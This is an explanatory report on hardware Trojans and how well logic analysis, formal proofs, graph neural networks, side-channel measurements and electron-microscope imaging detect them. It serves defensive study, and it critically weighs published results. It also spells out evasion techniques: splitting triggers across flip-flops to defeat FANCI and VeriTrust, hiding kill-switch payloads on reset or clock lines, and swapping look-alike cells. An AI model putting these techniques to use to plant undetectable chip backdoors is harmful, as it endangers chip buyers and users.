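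The contest also exposed a weakness that FANCI's developers already knew about. FANCI usually stops its analysis at flip-flops, so a designer can split up a rare condition by putting flip-flops between its gates. One team added so many flip-flops that anyone reading the netlist could see something was wrong, but FANCI could not easily locate the backdoor.

### One design that evades three detectors

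*VeriTrust*, another detector, by a Hong Kong group (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2013), records which input combinations of each logic block occur during testing. It then lets the block output anything for the combinations that never occurred, and checks whether any input has become unnecessary. In the example circuit, no test sets t₁ and t₂ to 1 together. Ignoring those untested cases leaves d₁ AND d₂, which doesn't depend on t₁ or t₂, so VeriTrust flags both. It can also flag legitimate inputs if the tests are incomplete, but Zhang and colleagues wrote that it would never miss an input that serves only as a trigger.

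The following year, three members of the same group showed that it could. *DeTrust* describes how to spread a trigger across several stages separated by flip-flops and mix it with the circuit's normal logic. A simple version of the idea also works on the example. Let one flip-flop store h₁ = d₁ OR t₁ and another store h₂ = d₁ OR t₂. In the next clock cycle, the circuit computes

f = d₂ AND h₁ AND h₂

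with d₂ delayed by one cycle to match. This gives the same result as the original Trojan, one cycle later. But if the tests set t₁ and t₂ to 1 separately, each of them visibly affects a flip-flop, so neither is unnecessary. The last block also sees nothing new when the Trojan fires. Both h₁ and h₂ are 1 at that moment, but they are also both 1 whenever d₁ is 1, which happens in ordinary use.

FANCI does no better than VeriTrust. The inputs of the two OR gates have control values of 0.5, and those of the last block have values of 0.25, as do the inputs of any three-input AND gate. A threshold low enough to pass ordinary AND gates will pass the Trojan too. UCI also finds nothing, because no signal always matches one that influences it.

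Longer triggers need more stages. An attacker can compare 64 signals using 16 four-input AND gates, whose outputs feed four more, whose outputs feed a final one, with a flip-flop after each gate. Every control value in this 21-gate tree is 0.125, although the full condition occurs once in 2^64 random inputs. An attacker would prefer a part of the design that already has flip-flops in suitable places, since adding flip-flops delays the signals and might stand out.

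Zhang and colleagues built a processor attack that evaded both FANCI and VeriTrust and still passed functional tests. They also proposed extensions to the two tools, but these need much more computation because analysing several stages at once involves far more inputs per block.

Later detectors caught Trojans of this kind, according to *Novel Design of Hardware Trojan* (2020). These detectors measure how hard it is to set a wire to 0 or 1 and to see its effect at an output. One such measure, SCOAP, gives each chip input a score of 1 and adds up the effort gate by gate. For a four-input AND gate connected directly to chip inputs, setting the output to 0 scores 2 (one input, plus 1 for the gate), and setting it to 1 scores 5 (all four inputs, plus 1 for the gate). Trigger wires tend to have high scores. The paper also presents a Trojan design intended to defeat these detectors.

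### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof instead of tests. The proof covers every input, including the one that sets off the Trojan, so in principle a rare trigger gives the attacker no advantage. However, the proof establishes only the statement someone has written down, under the assumptions they made.

Equivalence checking proves that two versions of a design compute the same thing. Chip companies can use it to compare the RTL with the netlist, which would expose a Trojan added by a corrupted synthesis program. If the Trojan was already in the RTL, both versions contain it and the design passes the check. To catch that Trojan, the defender would need to compare the RTL with a trustworthy model written separately, and often none exists.

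Assumptions in a proof can also hide a Trojan. When Popryho and colleagues made test Trojans for their 2025 study of industrial-scale designs, they held each trigger at its inactive value and used an equivalence checker to prove that the altered netlist matched the original. The proofs were correct, but they did not cover what happens when the trigger fires.

Property checking needs no second version of the design. An engineer states a rule, such as "the processor enters privileged mode only after a reset or through one of the documented routes", and a program either proves it or finds a sequence of inputs that breaks it. Sturton and colleagues point out that verifying only the logic for entering privileged mode would have exposed their own backdoor. The same rule might not catch Hicks's memory-redirecting Trojan, because it sends a false privilege signal to the memory unit and needn't change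 the processor's own mode.

To look for a kill switch, an engineer could try to prove that the main clock stops only when the documented power controls request it. This check would expose an extra input to the clock's AND gate, and it is easier because the logic that controls clocks and resets is small compared with the whole chip. But each of the other ways to disable a chip needs its own rule. A general rule that the chip must always respond to a request would cover more of them, but it involves so much of the design that proving it may be infeasible.

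Information-flow tracking proves where data can go. Gate-level tracking, which Mohit Tiwari and colleagues introduced in 2009, gives each signal an extra label bit that is 1 if the signal carries information from a marked source, such as an encryption key. For an AND gate with inputs a and b and labels Lₐ and L_b, the output's label is

L = (Lₐ AND b) OR (L_b AND a) OR (Lₐ AND L_b)

If a carries part of the key and b is an unmarked 0, the output is 0 regardless of the key, so the label is also 0. An engineer can then try to prove that the label at the debug port is always 0, which would mean that no part of the key can reach the port through the circuit's logic. This proof would not rule out a leak through power use, because the labels follow only digital values.

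The method can also help detect a kill switch. The engineer marks everything that arrives from outside and tries to prove that none of it can influence the clock or the reset line. This would catch a switch triggered by a network packet, but not a time bomb with its own counter. The engineer also has to allow exceptions, which a Trojan might exploit. For example, encrypted output depends on the key by design, so that flow has to be permitted, and a Trojan might use the same route.

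Popryho and colleagues note that writing complete rules also takes considerable effort. When a rule fails, engineers may still have to search a large region of logic for the cause. These methods are most useful for a few small, critical blocks with clear rules. They will not detect a Trojan that breaks none of the rules.

### Near-perfect scores on small circuits

Machine learning could remove the need to write detection rules by hand. Most of the recent detectors treat a netlist as a graph, with gates as nodes and wires as connections. A graph neural network describes each gate using information from neighbouring gates, and learns from labelled examples which patterns suggest a Trojan.

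Bhunia, Kule and Rahaman (2026), in *An Enhanced Adaptive Graph Neural Network (AGNN) for Hardware Trojan Identification*, report 99.95 percent accuracy for their detector. Their examples come from Trust-Hub, the public collection of infected circuits that Shakya and colleagues described. The average detection rate is 99.59 percent, and the detector correctly passes 99.98 percent of normal gates. These averages agree with the gate counts in the results, but some of the rates for individual circuits don't. For one circuit, the listed detection rate is 77.77 percent even though the detector found all nine Trojan gates.

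The 21 circuits contain between 17 and 9,577 normal gates each. Together they have about 75,000 normal gates and 1,479 Trojan gates, so about 2 percent of all gates are malicious. In one circuit the share is 10 percent. A detector that labelled every gate normal would therefore be 98 percent accurate on this collection while missing every Trojan gate.

The false alarm rate is low, at two in 75,000 normal gates, but a chip with a billion cells would produce about 27,000 false alarms at the same rate. There is little reason to expect that rate to hold, because the 21 circuits are versions of only nine designs, and seven of them are the same serial-port controller with different Trojans. If versions of one design appeared in both the training data and the test data, the network could have learned to recognise the clean controller rather than Trojans. Bhunia and colleagues do not say that they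 prevented this overlap.

FANCI and VeriTrust found every Trust-Hub Trojan they were tested on, but Trojans designed using DeTrust evaded both soon afterwards. High scores on Trust-Hub show that a detector recognises familiar Trojans in small circuits, but they are weak evidence that it can find new ones.

### The same kind of detector on larger designs

Popryho and colleagues tested this directly in 2025 by adding Trojans to seven designs, in places with high SCOAP scores. The designs had between 30,000 and 1.78 million nodes and up to 9.68 million connections. They then tried three detectors trained on Trust-Hub circuits. They had developed one, NetVGE, themselves, and another, Netwise, came from the same laboratory.

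The third detector, HW2VEC, is a general toolkit for learning from circuits. On the smallest design, it detected rare nodes but placed the trigger in the wrong region. On a design with 212,000 nodes, it did no better than chance for the rarest 1 percent of nodes, where a careful attacker would build the trigger. It could not process the four largest designs. To connect a trigger with a distant payload, it has to pass information through many layers of gates, which takes too much memory. Splitting the design into pieces saves memory but can cut the path between trigger and payload.

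Netwise and NetVGE could process all seven designs. Netwise became less sensitive on the four largest, while NetVGE reached an accuracy of 49 to 70 percent. Both highlighted parts of the affected regions, but neither identified the exact trigger logic. The accuracy figures don't separate missed Trojans from false alarms, so they can't be used to estimate an inspector's workload.

The new designs were larger than the training circuits, but they also had different structures, unfamiliar Trojans and a much smaller share of malicious nodes, so size alone may not explain the failures. Testing familiar Trojans in the large designs, and the new ones in small circuits, would help to separate these causes. A defender facing a real attack would have all of these problems at once, so the practical conclusion still holds.

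### Ranking nearly ten million nodes

In 2026 Popryho and colleagues proposed a detector, ADVERSARIAL, that learns only from the design under inspection and needs no labelled examples of Trojans. It first rewrites the netlist using only two-input AND gates and inverters, and merges duplicate logic. It then learns which connections are typical of the design and ranks every node by how unusual its surroundings are, so that an inspector can start with the most unusual.

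The results give the share of Trojan nodes that an inspector would come across after checking the top 5, 10 or 20 percent of the list. A selection:

| Design | Nodes | Top 5% | Top 10% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c6288, a small test circuit | 2,457 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| s15850, a small test circuit | 3,557 | 5% | 10% | 31% |
| Ibex processor | 14,013 | 10% | 90% | 95% |
| mor1kx processor | 95,759 | 18% | 90% | 94% |
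| Small processor with AES circuits | 2.47 million | 38% | 90% | 97% |
| Small processor with more AES circuits | 9.87 million | 42% | 90% | 97% |

Checking nodes at random would find 5, 10 and 20 percent on average, so on s15850 the method is no better than chance until the inspector goes beyond the top 10 percent. It works much better on the large designs. However, all six designs with more than 14,000 nodes have the same 90 percent in the middle column, although their sizes differ by a factor of 700. This is surprisingly regular, and another group should try to repeat the result.

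For the largest design, the top 10 percent contains about 987,000 nodes, of which 154 belong to Trojans and the rest are false alarms. An inspector would see some 6,400 harmless nodes for each malicious one, and checking them all at one node per second would take more than 11 days without a break. Recognising one malicious node could be enough to start an investigation, but a single AND gate rarely looks malicious by itself. For a chip like Rubin, which has some 34 billion gates, checking the top 10 percent at the same speed would take over a century.

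Running the detector on such a chip would also take a lot of computation. Popryho and colleagues say the computation grows linearly with the number of connections, and their measurements on a single processor core fit this. But their analysis gives a steeper formula for the training step, m√n log n, for n nodes and m connections. Increasing the number of nodes from 9.87 million to 34 billion multiplies the work by about 3,400 if the growth is linear, and by about 300,000 if the formula is right.

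The largest designs may also be unusually easy to search for Trojans. Each consists of a small open-source processor of about 9,600 nodes and a very large amount of AES circuitry. AES circuitry is repetitive, and the researchers think repetition makes a Trojan stand out more. AI chips are repetitive too, so Trojans might also stand out in them. But if an attacker puts a Trojan into the source code of a processing core, every copy of the core will contain it, and the Trojan becomes part of the repeated pattern.

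The Trust-Hub circuits, at least, contained no test circuitry, so the results on them leave out one common source of false alarms. The researchers recommend filtering it out beforehand. They argue that a Trojan could hardly imitate normal logic perfectly while tapping the signals it needs, but they didn't test this against an attacker who knew the method. UCI, FANCI and VeriTrust all looked strong until someone tested them against attackers who knew how they worked.

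### Language models as authors and inspectors

Popryho's team created the unfamiliar Trojans in the 2025 study by asking a large language model for varied triggers and payloads, which people then reviewed and turned into templates. One trigger fires when the input is close to a secret value rather than equal to it, and another when an expected event has not happened for a long time. Some payloads would suit a kill switch, such as one that forces a control circuit into a valid state and keeps it there.

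A separate small neural network, not the language model, ranked possible locations for the Trojans, using records of which earlier insertions had passed the checks and were likely to be hard to detect. For a design with 367,000 nodes, the whole process took about 55 minutes, including 6 for the insertion itself. The study shows that defenders can no longer count on attackers reusing a few well-known designs. However, the inserted payloads were harmless stand-ins, so it doesn't show that a language model can plant a working kill switch without help.

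Researchers have also used language processing to find Trojans. LMDet, a 2018 method in Bhunia and colleagues' comparison, treats circuits like text and looks for passages that seem unnatural. It detected 96.5 percent of Trojan paths and correctly identified 97.7 percent of normal ones.

A current language model could try reading the RTL together with its documentation and looking for logic that has no stated purpose, much as a human reviewer would to recognise a backdoor. None of these detectors does this. The approach would depend on how complete the documentation is, and a malicious supplier could write a plausible explanation for the extra logic. A convincing test would use large designs, include clean ones to measure false alarms, and let the people hiding the Trojans try them against the model first.

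## Can power, timing and electromagnetic measurements expose an altered chip?

Power, timing and electromagnetic measurements can expose a Trojan that is large relative to the circuit under test, provided the tester has a Trojan-free reference for comparison. In simulations, they have detected Trojans that make up only 0.01 percent of a small circuit. On a chip with a billion gates, that share is 100,000 gates, about 75 times as many as King's login backdoor needed.

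Here the design is again assumed to be trustworthy, and the tests check whether the foundry changed it. A Trojan can leave every output correct and still draw extra current, slow a signal, or alter the radio waves the chip emits. Engineers call such physical quantities side channels because they reflect a chip's activity without being part of its intended output. Many side-channel tests can work without triggering the Trojan's payload, and they leave the chip intact.

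### Fingerprinting a batch of chips

Dakshi Agrawal and colleagues set out the basic method in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (2007). A tester takes a few chips from a batch, runs the same inputs through each one and records a side channel such as power use. The tester then opens these chips and compares them layer by layer with the original masks. If they are clean, their recordings become the fingerprint for the whole batch. The tester runs the same inputs through the remaining chips and sets aside any whose recordings differ too much from the fingerprint. This can also catch a foundry that altered only some of the chips.

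UNM's *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), a set of lecture slides from the University of New Mexico, gives a chip's power use as

P = (½CV² + QV) × f × N + I_leak × V

where V is the supply voltage, f the clock frequency and N the amount of switching. C is the electrical capacitance that the gates have to charge, and Q is the charge they waste each time they switch. The first part of the formula applies only to gates that switch. The second part is leakage, the current that flows even through idle gates, and it depends on how many gates there are. Slowing the clock reduces the first part and leaves the second unchanged, so a tester can separate the two by measuring at different speeds.

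Measurement noise and process variation can both hide a Trojan's contribution. Averaging many readings reduces the noise, which changes from one reading to the next, but not the process variation, which is a property of the chip and stays the same. The statistical problem is therefore to distinguish a Trojan from process variation.

Agrawal's team exploited patterns in process variation. A chip with fast transistors, for example, tends to draw more current throughout the recording, so the whole curve moves up. If each recording is a point in a space with one dimension per sample, the clean chips spread out widely in a few directions and hardly at all in others. The team looked for outliers in the directions with little spread. A Trojan that draws current only at certain moments changes the shape of the curve, so it can stand out even if the chip's total power use is normal.

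Agrawal and colleagues tried this using simulated power use from encryption circuits, with process variation of up to 7.5 percent and Trojans triggered by a counter or by a particular value. They could detect Trojans between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the size of the main circuit. They warned that finding even smaller Trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require engineers to design chips differently.

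### The arithmetic of a large chip

If a foundry adds a 100-gate Trojan to a chip with a billion gates, and all gates leak about equally, total leakage rises by one ten-millionth. Process variation changes total leakage by several percent from chip to chip. At 5 percent, that variation is 500,000 times as large as the Trojan's contribution.

Averaging n readings divides the random error by √n. With an error of 1 percent per reading, reducing the noise to the size of the Trojan's signal would take 10 billion readings, or about 116 days at a thousand readings per second. Averaging would not reduce the 5 percent difference between chips.

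Averaging over many chips reduces that difference, provided the variation is random and every chip contains the Trojan. Measuring a smaller region also helps, because the Trojan makes up a larger share of it. The table shows how much averaging would reduce each disturbance to the size of the signal from 100 gates. Reliable detection would need roughly ten times as much averaging.

| What the tester measures | Trojan's share of the leakage | Readings to average out 1% noise | Chips to average out 5% variation |
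|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chip, 1 billion gates | 1 in 10 million | 10 billion | 250 billion |
| Region of 100,000 gates | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2,500 |
| Region of 10,000 gates | 1 in 100 | 1 | 25 |

Small regions bring back the problem of false alarms. A billion-gate chip has 10,000 regions of 100,000 gates. A tester who flags every region more than three standard deviations from normal will flag about 27 on a clean chip. Measuring them again won't clear them, because the variation is in the chip itself. Comparing chips might, because a Trojan in the masks is in the same place on every chip and random outliers are not.

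### Timing one path at a time

A signal travels from one flip-flop to the next through a chain of gates called a path. A single extra gate can add several percent to a path's delay, however large the rest of the chip is. In *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* (2008), Jin and Makris proposed timing many paths for this reason. They thought one power fingerprint was too vague to describe a large design.

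In one test of timing measurements, researchers simulated an encryption circuit about as large as 3,147 simple gates, whose delays varied randomly by up to 7.5 percent. For each chip they recorded 10,432 delays, one for each combination of 163 test patterns and 64 outputs. They reduced the delays at each output to three numbers, so that each chip was a point in a three-dimensional plot for that output. In each plot they drew the tightest convex surface around 990 clean chips, and they flagged any chip that fell far outside the surface in at least one plot.

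With this method, how a Trojan connects to the circuit can matter more than its size. The method caught every chip with a Trojan about the size of four gates, or 0.13 percent of the circuit, at all three locations tested. It caught only 36 percent of the chips with a Trojan counter six times as large. The small Trojan put an extra gate into a signal path, while the counter only tapped a wire, which slows the signal slightly by adding electrical load.

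These detection rates are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give a false alarm rate. All the clean chips were used to draw the surface, so none were left to test how often it would flag a clean chip. In practice, the tester would also have to open the reference chips to confirm that they were clean, which is unlikely to happen for 990 chips.

To measure the delays, a tester can use clock sweeping, which Tehranipoor (2015) describes in *Design-for-Hardware-Trust Techniques, Detection Strategies and Metrics for Hardware Trojans*, a report to the US Army Research Office. The tester applies the same pattern at higher and higher clock speeds. Once the time between ticks is shorter than a path's delay, the flip-flop at the end of the path stores a wrong value, and the speed at which this first happens gives the delay. Chip companies already do something similar to sort chips by speed,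 so the method needs no extra circuitry.

In a simulated 90 nm circuit, a Trojan's payload gate added 39 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to a path when the gate was nearby and 198 when it was far away. A trigger tapping a wire added between 30 and 189 picoseconds. Tehranipoor's group then simulated six Trojans in a circuit with 4,046 gates, raising the clock speed in steps that each shortened the clock period by 10 picoseconds. The method detected five of the Trojans on every chip and the sixth on 64 percent of chips. The sixth had the same structure as one of the others, but fewer of the measured paths passed through it.

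They also tested real hardware, using 44 FPGA boards, 12 of them with Trojans. For both Trojans tested, all 12 stood out clearly from the 32 clean boards. However, the boards could change the clock only in steps of 200 picoseconds, which was too coarse to detect a tapped wire, so both Trojans had gates directly in the signal's path.

Clock sweeping also can't time a path faster than the quickest clock the tester can apply. In one test circuit, a clock twice as fast as the slowest path allows could check 79 percent of the gate outputs. Reaching 95 percent took a clock five times as fast, which a real chip or tester may not be able to handle. Tehranipoor suggests using power measurements for the short paths, where gates tend to switch more often.

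### Sensors and separate power pins

In 2010, Jim Aarestad and colleagues tested a way to measure regions of manufactured chips, as UNM's slides describe. They used 45 chips made in a 65 nm process, each with an array of 4,000 cells, and measured the leakage current through four power connections at once. Extra current in one corner flows mostly through the nearest connections. On clean chips, the currents through any two connections rise and fall together, so plotting one against the other gives points close to a line. A Trojan near one connection moves the chip's point away from that line.

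The researchers simulated Trojans by switching on a transistor that drew between 8 and 62 microamperes at one of nine places. This gave 4,050 sets of measurements with a simulated Trojan current and 45 without. The chips' power wiring differed in resistance, which made the measurements harder to compare. Small calibration circuits under each connection let the team correct for this, and more of the simulated Trojans then fell outside the normal range. High leakage nearby made them harder to detect.

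The variation in this experiment was real, but the targets were easy to detect. An idle gate in such a process typically leaks nanoamperes, so even 8 microamperes probably represents a hundred gates or more. The chips were also tiny, so each measured region was small.

Sensors on the chip can measure timing too. In *On Detecting Delay Anomalies Introduced by Hardware Trojans* (2016), Ismari, Plusquellic and colleagues used a sensor with a resolution of about 25 picoseconds to look for small systematic changes in path delays. They averaged each path's delay over many chips and compared the result with one simulation of the trusted design. Random differences tend to cancel out, while the delay from a Trojan present in every chip remains. This removes the need for a golden chip, but averaging doesn't remove errors in the simulation, which could look like a Trojan.

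A ring oscillator, the same loop of gates that Perez and Pagliarini used in their Trojan, can also serve as a sensor. Extra current nearby lowers the local voltage, which slows the loop. Tehranipoor's group tested a network of these in a manufactured 90 nm chip. All such sensors must be in the design from the start, and the foundry that might add a Trojan also makes the sensors.

### Comparing a chip with itself

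Two regions of one chip share much of the same process variation, so one can serve as a reference for the other. Du, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Self-Referencing* (2010), developed a power test from this idea. The tester uses inputs that keep one region busy and the others as quiet as possible, measures the current, and repeats this for each region. For regions i and j, the test computes

S = (I_i − I_j) / I_i

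where I_i and I_j are the two currents. If the chip's transistors all draw a little more current than usual, both currents grow by the same factor and S stays the same. For regions with 1,000 and 800 switching gates, S is 0.2 on a fast chip and on a slow one. If a Trojan adds 10 switching gates to the first region, S rises to about 0.208.

In simulation, the team hid a Trojan smaller than 0.01 percent of the area in an arithmetic circuit and varied the transistors' switching voltage by up to 20 percent. The test caught 94.1 percent of the altered chips and wrongly flagged 0.9 percent of the clean ones. For a signal filter, the rates were 93.4 and 2.3 percent. On ten FPGAs programmed with a small processor, the test identified the two that contained a Trojan, which took up 0.08 percent of the area, and located the region it was in. The limits for a normal chip came from the eight clean FPGAs,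 so the test still relied on golden chips. Two of those eight were also used as test cases.

Du and colleagues argue that the method scales because a chip twice as large can have twice as many regions. The formula does scale this way, but the test must also keep the other regions inactive or measure each region's current separately. On a billion-gate chip, the current from a region of 100,000 gates would have to be distinguished from the leakage of 10,000 times as many gates.

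The regions also have to be alike. A Trojan of 100 active gates changes the current of a 100,000-gate region by 0.1 percent. Random differences between gates would mostly cancel out, so even if each gate's current varied by 10 percent, the region's total would vary by only about 0.03 percent. But if transistors on one side of the chip drew 1 percent more current than those on the other, that gradient would be ten times the Trojan's signal. Du and colleagues assume in their derivation that such gradients are negligible, though they acknowledge that the gradients still cause some variation.

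Identical regions are the easiest to compare. In *Hardware Trojan Detection By Symmetry Breaking In Path Delays*, Yoshimizu looks for paths designed to be symmetrical and checks whether their delays still match. The repeated cores of an AI chip should suit this approach, and comparing neighbouring copies would limit the effect of gradients. As with logic tests, the comparison can't reveal a change made in every copy.

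### Listening with a probe

Changing currents give off electromagnetic waves, and a small probe held over a chip mainly picks up those from the circuits beneath it, so a tester can measure one area without a separate power connection. In *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) scanned an FPGA at each position in an 8 × 8 grid. The signal measured 32 to 37 millivolts without an encryption circuit and 60 to 80 with one. They used this difference to choose where to place the probe.

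One method needs no golden chip (a trusted copy for reference) because it compares recordings of the same chip taken at different times. Software turns each recording into a picture of how its frequencies change over time, and a neural network reduces the picture to a list of numbers. A statistical model then sorts the recordings into clusters. If a second, clearly separate cluster appears, the chip may have a Trojan that was active for part of the test.

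The probe was tested on four Trojans in an AES circuit. One leaked the key after a certain sequence of inputs and stayed active from then on. Across 1,000 inputs, the recordings formed two distinct clusters, one from before the Trojan activated and one from after. Two others switched off the encryption, but a tester who triggered one of those would notice the unencrypted output without the probe. The probe is therefore most useful for detecting key leaks, which leave the output correct.

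Tahghigh and Salmani knew the triggers and applied them, whereas a real tester would have to set off the Trojan by luck. They expect triggered Trojans to appear in perhaps 2 to 5 percent of recordings, but their rule treats a chip as clean unless about 20 percent of the recordings are unusual. One of their Trojans was active in 106 of 1,000 rounds, or about 11 percent, so the rule could clear a chip even after its Trojan had been activated. A processor with several normal modes of operation might also produce several clusters of recordings without any Trojan.

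Some Trojans are always active, so testers cannot compare measurements from before and after activation. In *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026), Tahghigh and Salmani analyse the same signal in time windows of different lengths and count how many statistical groups are needed to describe it. The number changed markedly with window length for a clean AES circuit, but stayed lower and steadier for one with an always-on Trojan, at about three groups over the middle range of windows. They set no threshold for how little variation indicates a Trojan, so someone with a single unknown chip would need another example to judge it by, which is close to needing a golden chip again.

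Probe size limits what these scans could find on an AI chip. The probe in the 8 × 8 scan was 1.25 millimetres wide. Advanced processes fit more than 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, or about ten million gates, so 100 extra gates would be one part in 100,000 of the gates such a probe covers.

Another limitation of FPGA experiments is that researchers can load a clean design and an altered one onto the same chip, so the results may not reflect natural differences between chips. In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) instead test ordinary manufactured microcontrollers, small processors for embedded devices. They train a neural network only on power recordings from unmodified parts, then use it to flag unfamiliar recordings. They propose using this method for quick screening before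 laboratory inspections, which take days or weeks per device.

Nobody can add transistors to a microcontroller after buying it, so tampering tests on such parts mostly show whether a method can detect altered software. That is useful to a buyer, but it is little evidence of whether the method would detect a Trojan added by a foundry. Aarestad's chips are closer to an example of foundry tampering, although they are much older and used a switchable current to imitate the Trojans.

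### Changes that leave almost no signal

A dormant trigger still leaks current, and its gates can switch when the wires they monitor change. Testers can look for this switching without finding the full value that activates the trigger. An attacker can reduce the switching by choosing wires that rarely change. At the end of one path in Tehranipoor's test circuit, the signal switched with only about 1 in 8,700 random patterns. A trigger connected there would be idle almost all the time, so testers would mostly have to detect it by its leakage current and the slight load it puts on the wire.

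In its designers' simulations, A2, the trigger that stores electric charge, delayed the wire it taps by only about 1 picosecond. The finest steps in Tehranipoor's simulations were 10 picoseconds, and Ismari's sensor resolves about 25 picoseconds. An attacker can reduce the load on a tapped wire further by placing a small amplifying gate between the wire and the trigger.

The trigger's power use is no easier to detect. In simulation, the ordinary version of A2's trigger uses at most 0.5 microwatts, and only during an attack. The processor around it used between 17 and 24 milliwatts while running benchmark programs, and repeated measurements varied by up to 3 microwatts. Averaging could deal with that noise, but if the power use of similar chips differs by 5 percent, that is about 1 milliwatt, or 2,000 times the trigger's maximum. The version with thicker transistors uses about a hundredth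 as much power as the ordinary trigger.

Whether delay tests can detect a kill switch also depends on where its payload sits. These tests normally time the data paths between flip-flops. A2's payload is a gate on a reset line, where timing is flexible, so it needn't slow any of those paths. A gate on the main clock line would delay every flip-flop equally, so the paths between them would appear unchanged. A gate on one branch of the clock network would be much easier to notice, because it would shift the measured delay of every path that crosses into or out of that branch. Testers worried about kill switches could measure the clock and reset networks directly, since these have far fewer wires than the rest of the chip.

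## Can imaging a chip show that nothing was changed?

Imaging can show that one particular chip matches its layout if the pictures are sharp enough and cover every layer an attacker could have changed. In a 2023 test on chips from four manufacturing processes, researchers found 37 of 40 planted changes with an electron microscope. A later study of the same pictures found cells that look identical but have opposite functions. Inspecting a chip this way also destroys it.

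A rare trigger doesn't hide a Trojan from imaging, because the Trojan's transistors appear in the picture whether or not they are active. But the method needs a layout that the inspector can trust. A buyer without a layout would have to reconstruct the circuit from the pictures and then work out what every part is for.

### From silicon to a list of cells

A chip's transistors lie beneath a stack of metal wiring, which has more than 15 layers in a modern processor, according to *The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, IEEE Spectrum, 2022). Electrons don't travel far into the material, as the physicist Mirko Holler explains in the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, so a scanning electron microscope (SEM) shows only the exposed surface. An inspector can grind down to the transistors from the top, photographing each layer, or remove the silicon underneath them, which takes only one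 set of pictures but leaves the wiring unseen.

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023) milled away most of the silicon from underneath, dissolved more of it with choline hydroxide, and took several thousand SEM pictures of the exposed cells. Each cell appears as a pattern of bright dots on a dark background. The dots are vias, small vertical metal plugs that connect the transistors to the wiring.

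Neighbouring pictures overlap by 10 percent, which lets software stitch them into one large image. The software then has to line up this image with the layout. Pictures taken from underneath are mirror images, and small stitching errors had distorted the whole image into a slight trapezoid. The team therefore had to correct its perspective as well as move and rotate it, as one would for a page photographed at an angle. Once the image and layout match, the layout gives the position of every cell, and a program can cut out a small picture of each one.

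To find added cells, the program checks the places where the layout shows only filler cells, which contain no logic. Vias in such a place suggest that someone has added a working cell. To find replaced cells, the program compares each cell with a reference picture of the same type of cell from the same chip. It flags a cell as suspicious if, for example, the layout lists it as a NAND gate but it looks unlike the other NAND gates. This comparison needs no golden chip, as long as the attacker has changed only a few cells of each type.

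### Forty planted changes

One of the researchers, Thorben Moos, had designed four chips as part of a doctorate and had them manufactured at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. Nobody could alter the finished chips, so Moos altered the layout files instead, making ten changes per chip at random positions. An unaltered chip differs from an altered file in the same way that an altered chip would differ from the original file. The colleagues who did the searching didn't know what had changed or where. Puschner and colleagues report these results:

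| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Computing time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

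That makes 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, or one in about 6,600. (Ruhr University Bochum's press release *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) gives the rounder figures of 500 false alarms and "more than 1.5 million" cells.) On the 28 nm chip, the program flagged 367 cells, seven of which were real changes. A person can look through 367 small pictures in an hour or two, so false alarms are only a nuisance on a chip of this size.

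Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. At 28 nm, a speck or hair can cover a whole row of cells. The researchers expect better results from a clean room and from microscopes designed for photographing chips. The equipment is the main barrier to repeating the work. In *Unlocking Hardware Security*, a talk about the project, Walendy, e7p and Becker say that the imaging needs an advanced laboratory but that ordinary computers can do the analysis.

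The tests included too few planted changes to measure the miss rate precisely. The method found all 18 replaced cells on the three older chips, but its true miss rate there could still be as high as 15 percent. At 28 nm, it missed three of six changes, so the true rate could be anywhere from 12 to 88 percent.

Added cells are easier to find because they put vias where there should be none. The A2 trigger and the key-leaking Trojan that Perez and Pagliarini manufactured both need extra circuitry in the gaps of a layout, so this search would have a good chance of finding them. It would not find a change made only to the wires, such as reconnecting the control input of an existing clock gate, because every cell would still look as it should. To rule out such changes, the inspector also has to photograph the metal layers.

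### Cells that look alike

The three misses at 28 nm could have come from poor pictures or from cells that really look alike. Better microscopes would solve the first problem but might not the second. The team had published its pictures and simplified layouts as *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, and Dorschel and colleagues used them in 2026 to separate the two causes.

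They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias. The 28 nm images were too noisy to find vias with a single brightness threshold, so the program gradually lowers the threshold and tracks each bright spot that appears. A real via appears early and stays separate for a long time, while a speck of noise soon merges with its surroundings. For each type of cell, the program lines up 50 examples and keeps only the vias that appear in most of them. This removes most of the dust and noise, leaving a pattern that depends on the cell's design.

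The researchers then compared all pairs of cell types that have the same width but different functions. Two vias match if the distance between them is less than half the process's minimum feature spacing. The similarity score is

similarity = matched positions / (matched positions + unmatched vias)

In their example, one cell has 13 vias and the other has 15. Twelve positions match, which leaves one unmatched via in the first cell and three in the second, so the score is 12/16 = 0.75. Cells with identical patterns score 1.

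The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the 90 nm, 65 nm and 40 nm processes and 0.5 for the 28 nm process. Five pairs scored 1 in the 28 nm library, as did one pair each in the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries. No pair in the 65 nm library scored 1, but the closest pair scored 0.97.

Four of the five pairs at 28 nm consist of an inverter and a buffer, which passes on its input unchanged. The fifth is an XOR gate and an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal. The pair at 90 nm is also an XOR and an XNOR, and the pair at 40 nm is a cell that supplies a constant 1 and a cell that supplies a constant 0. In every pair, one cell outputs the opposite of the other. Dorschel and colleagues call these pairs "invisible inversions".

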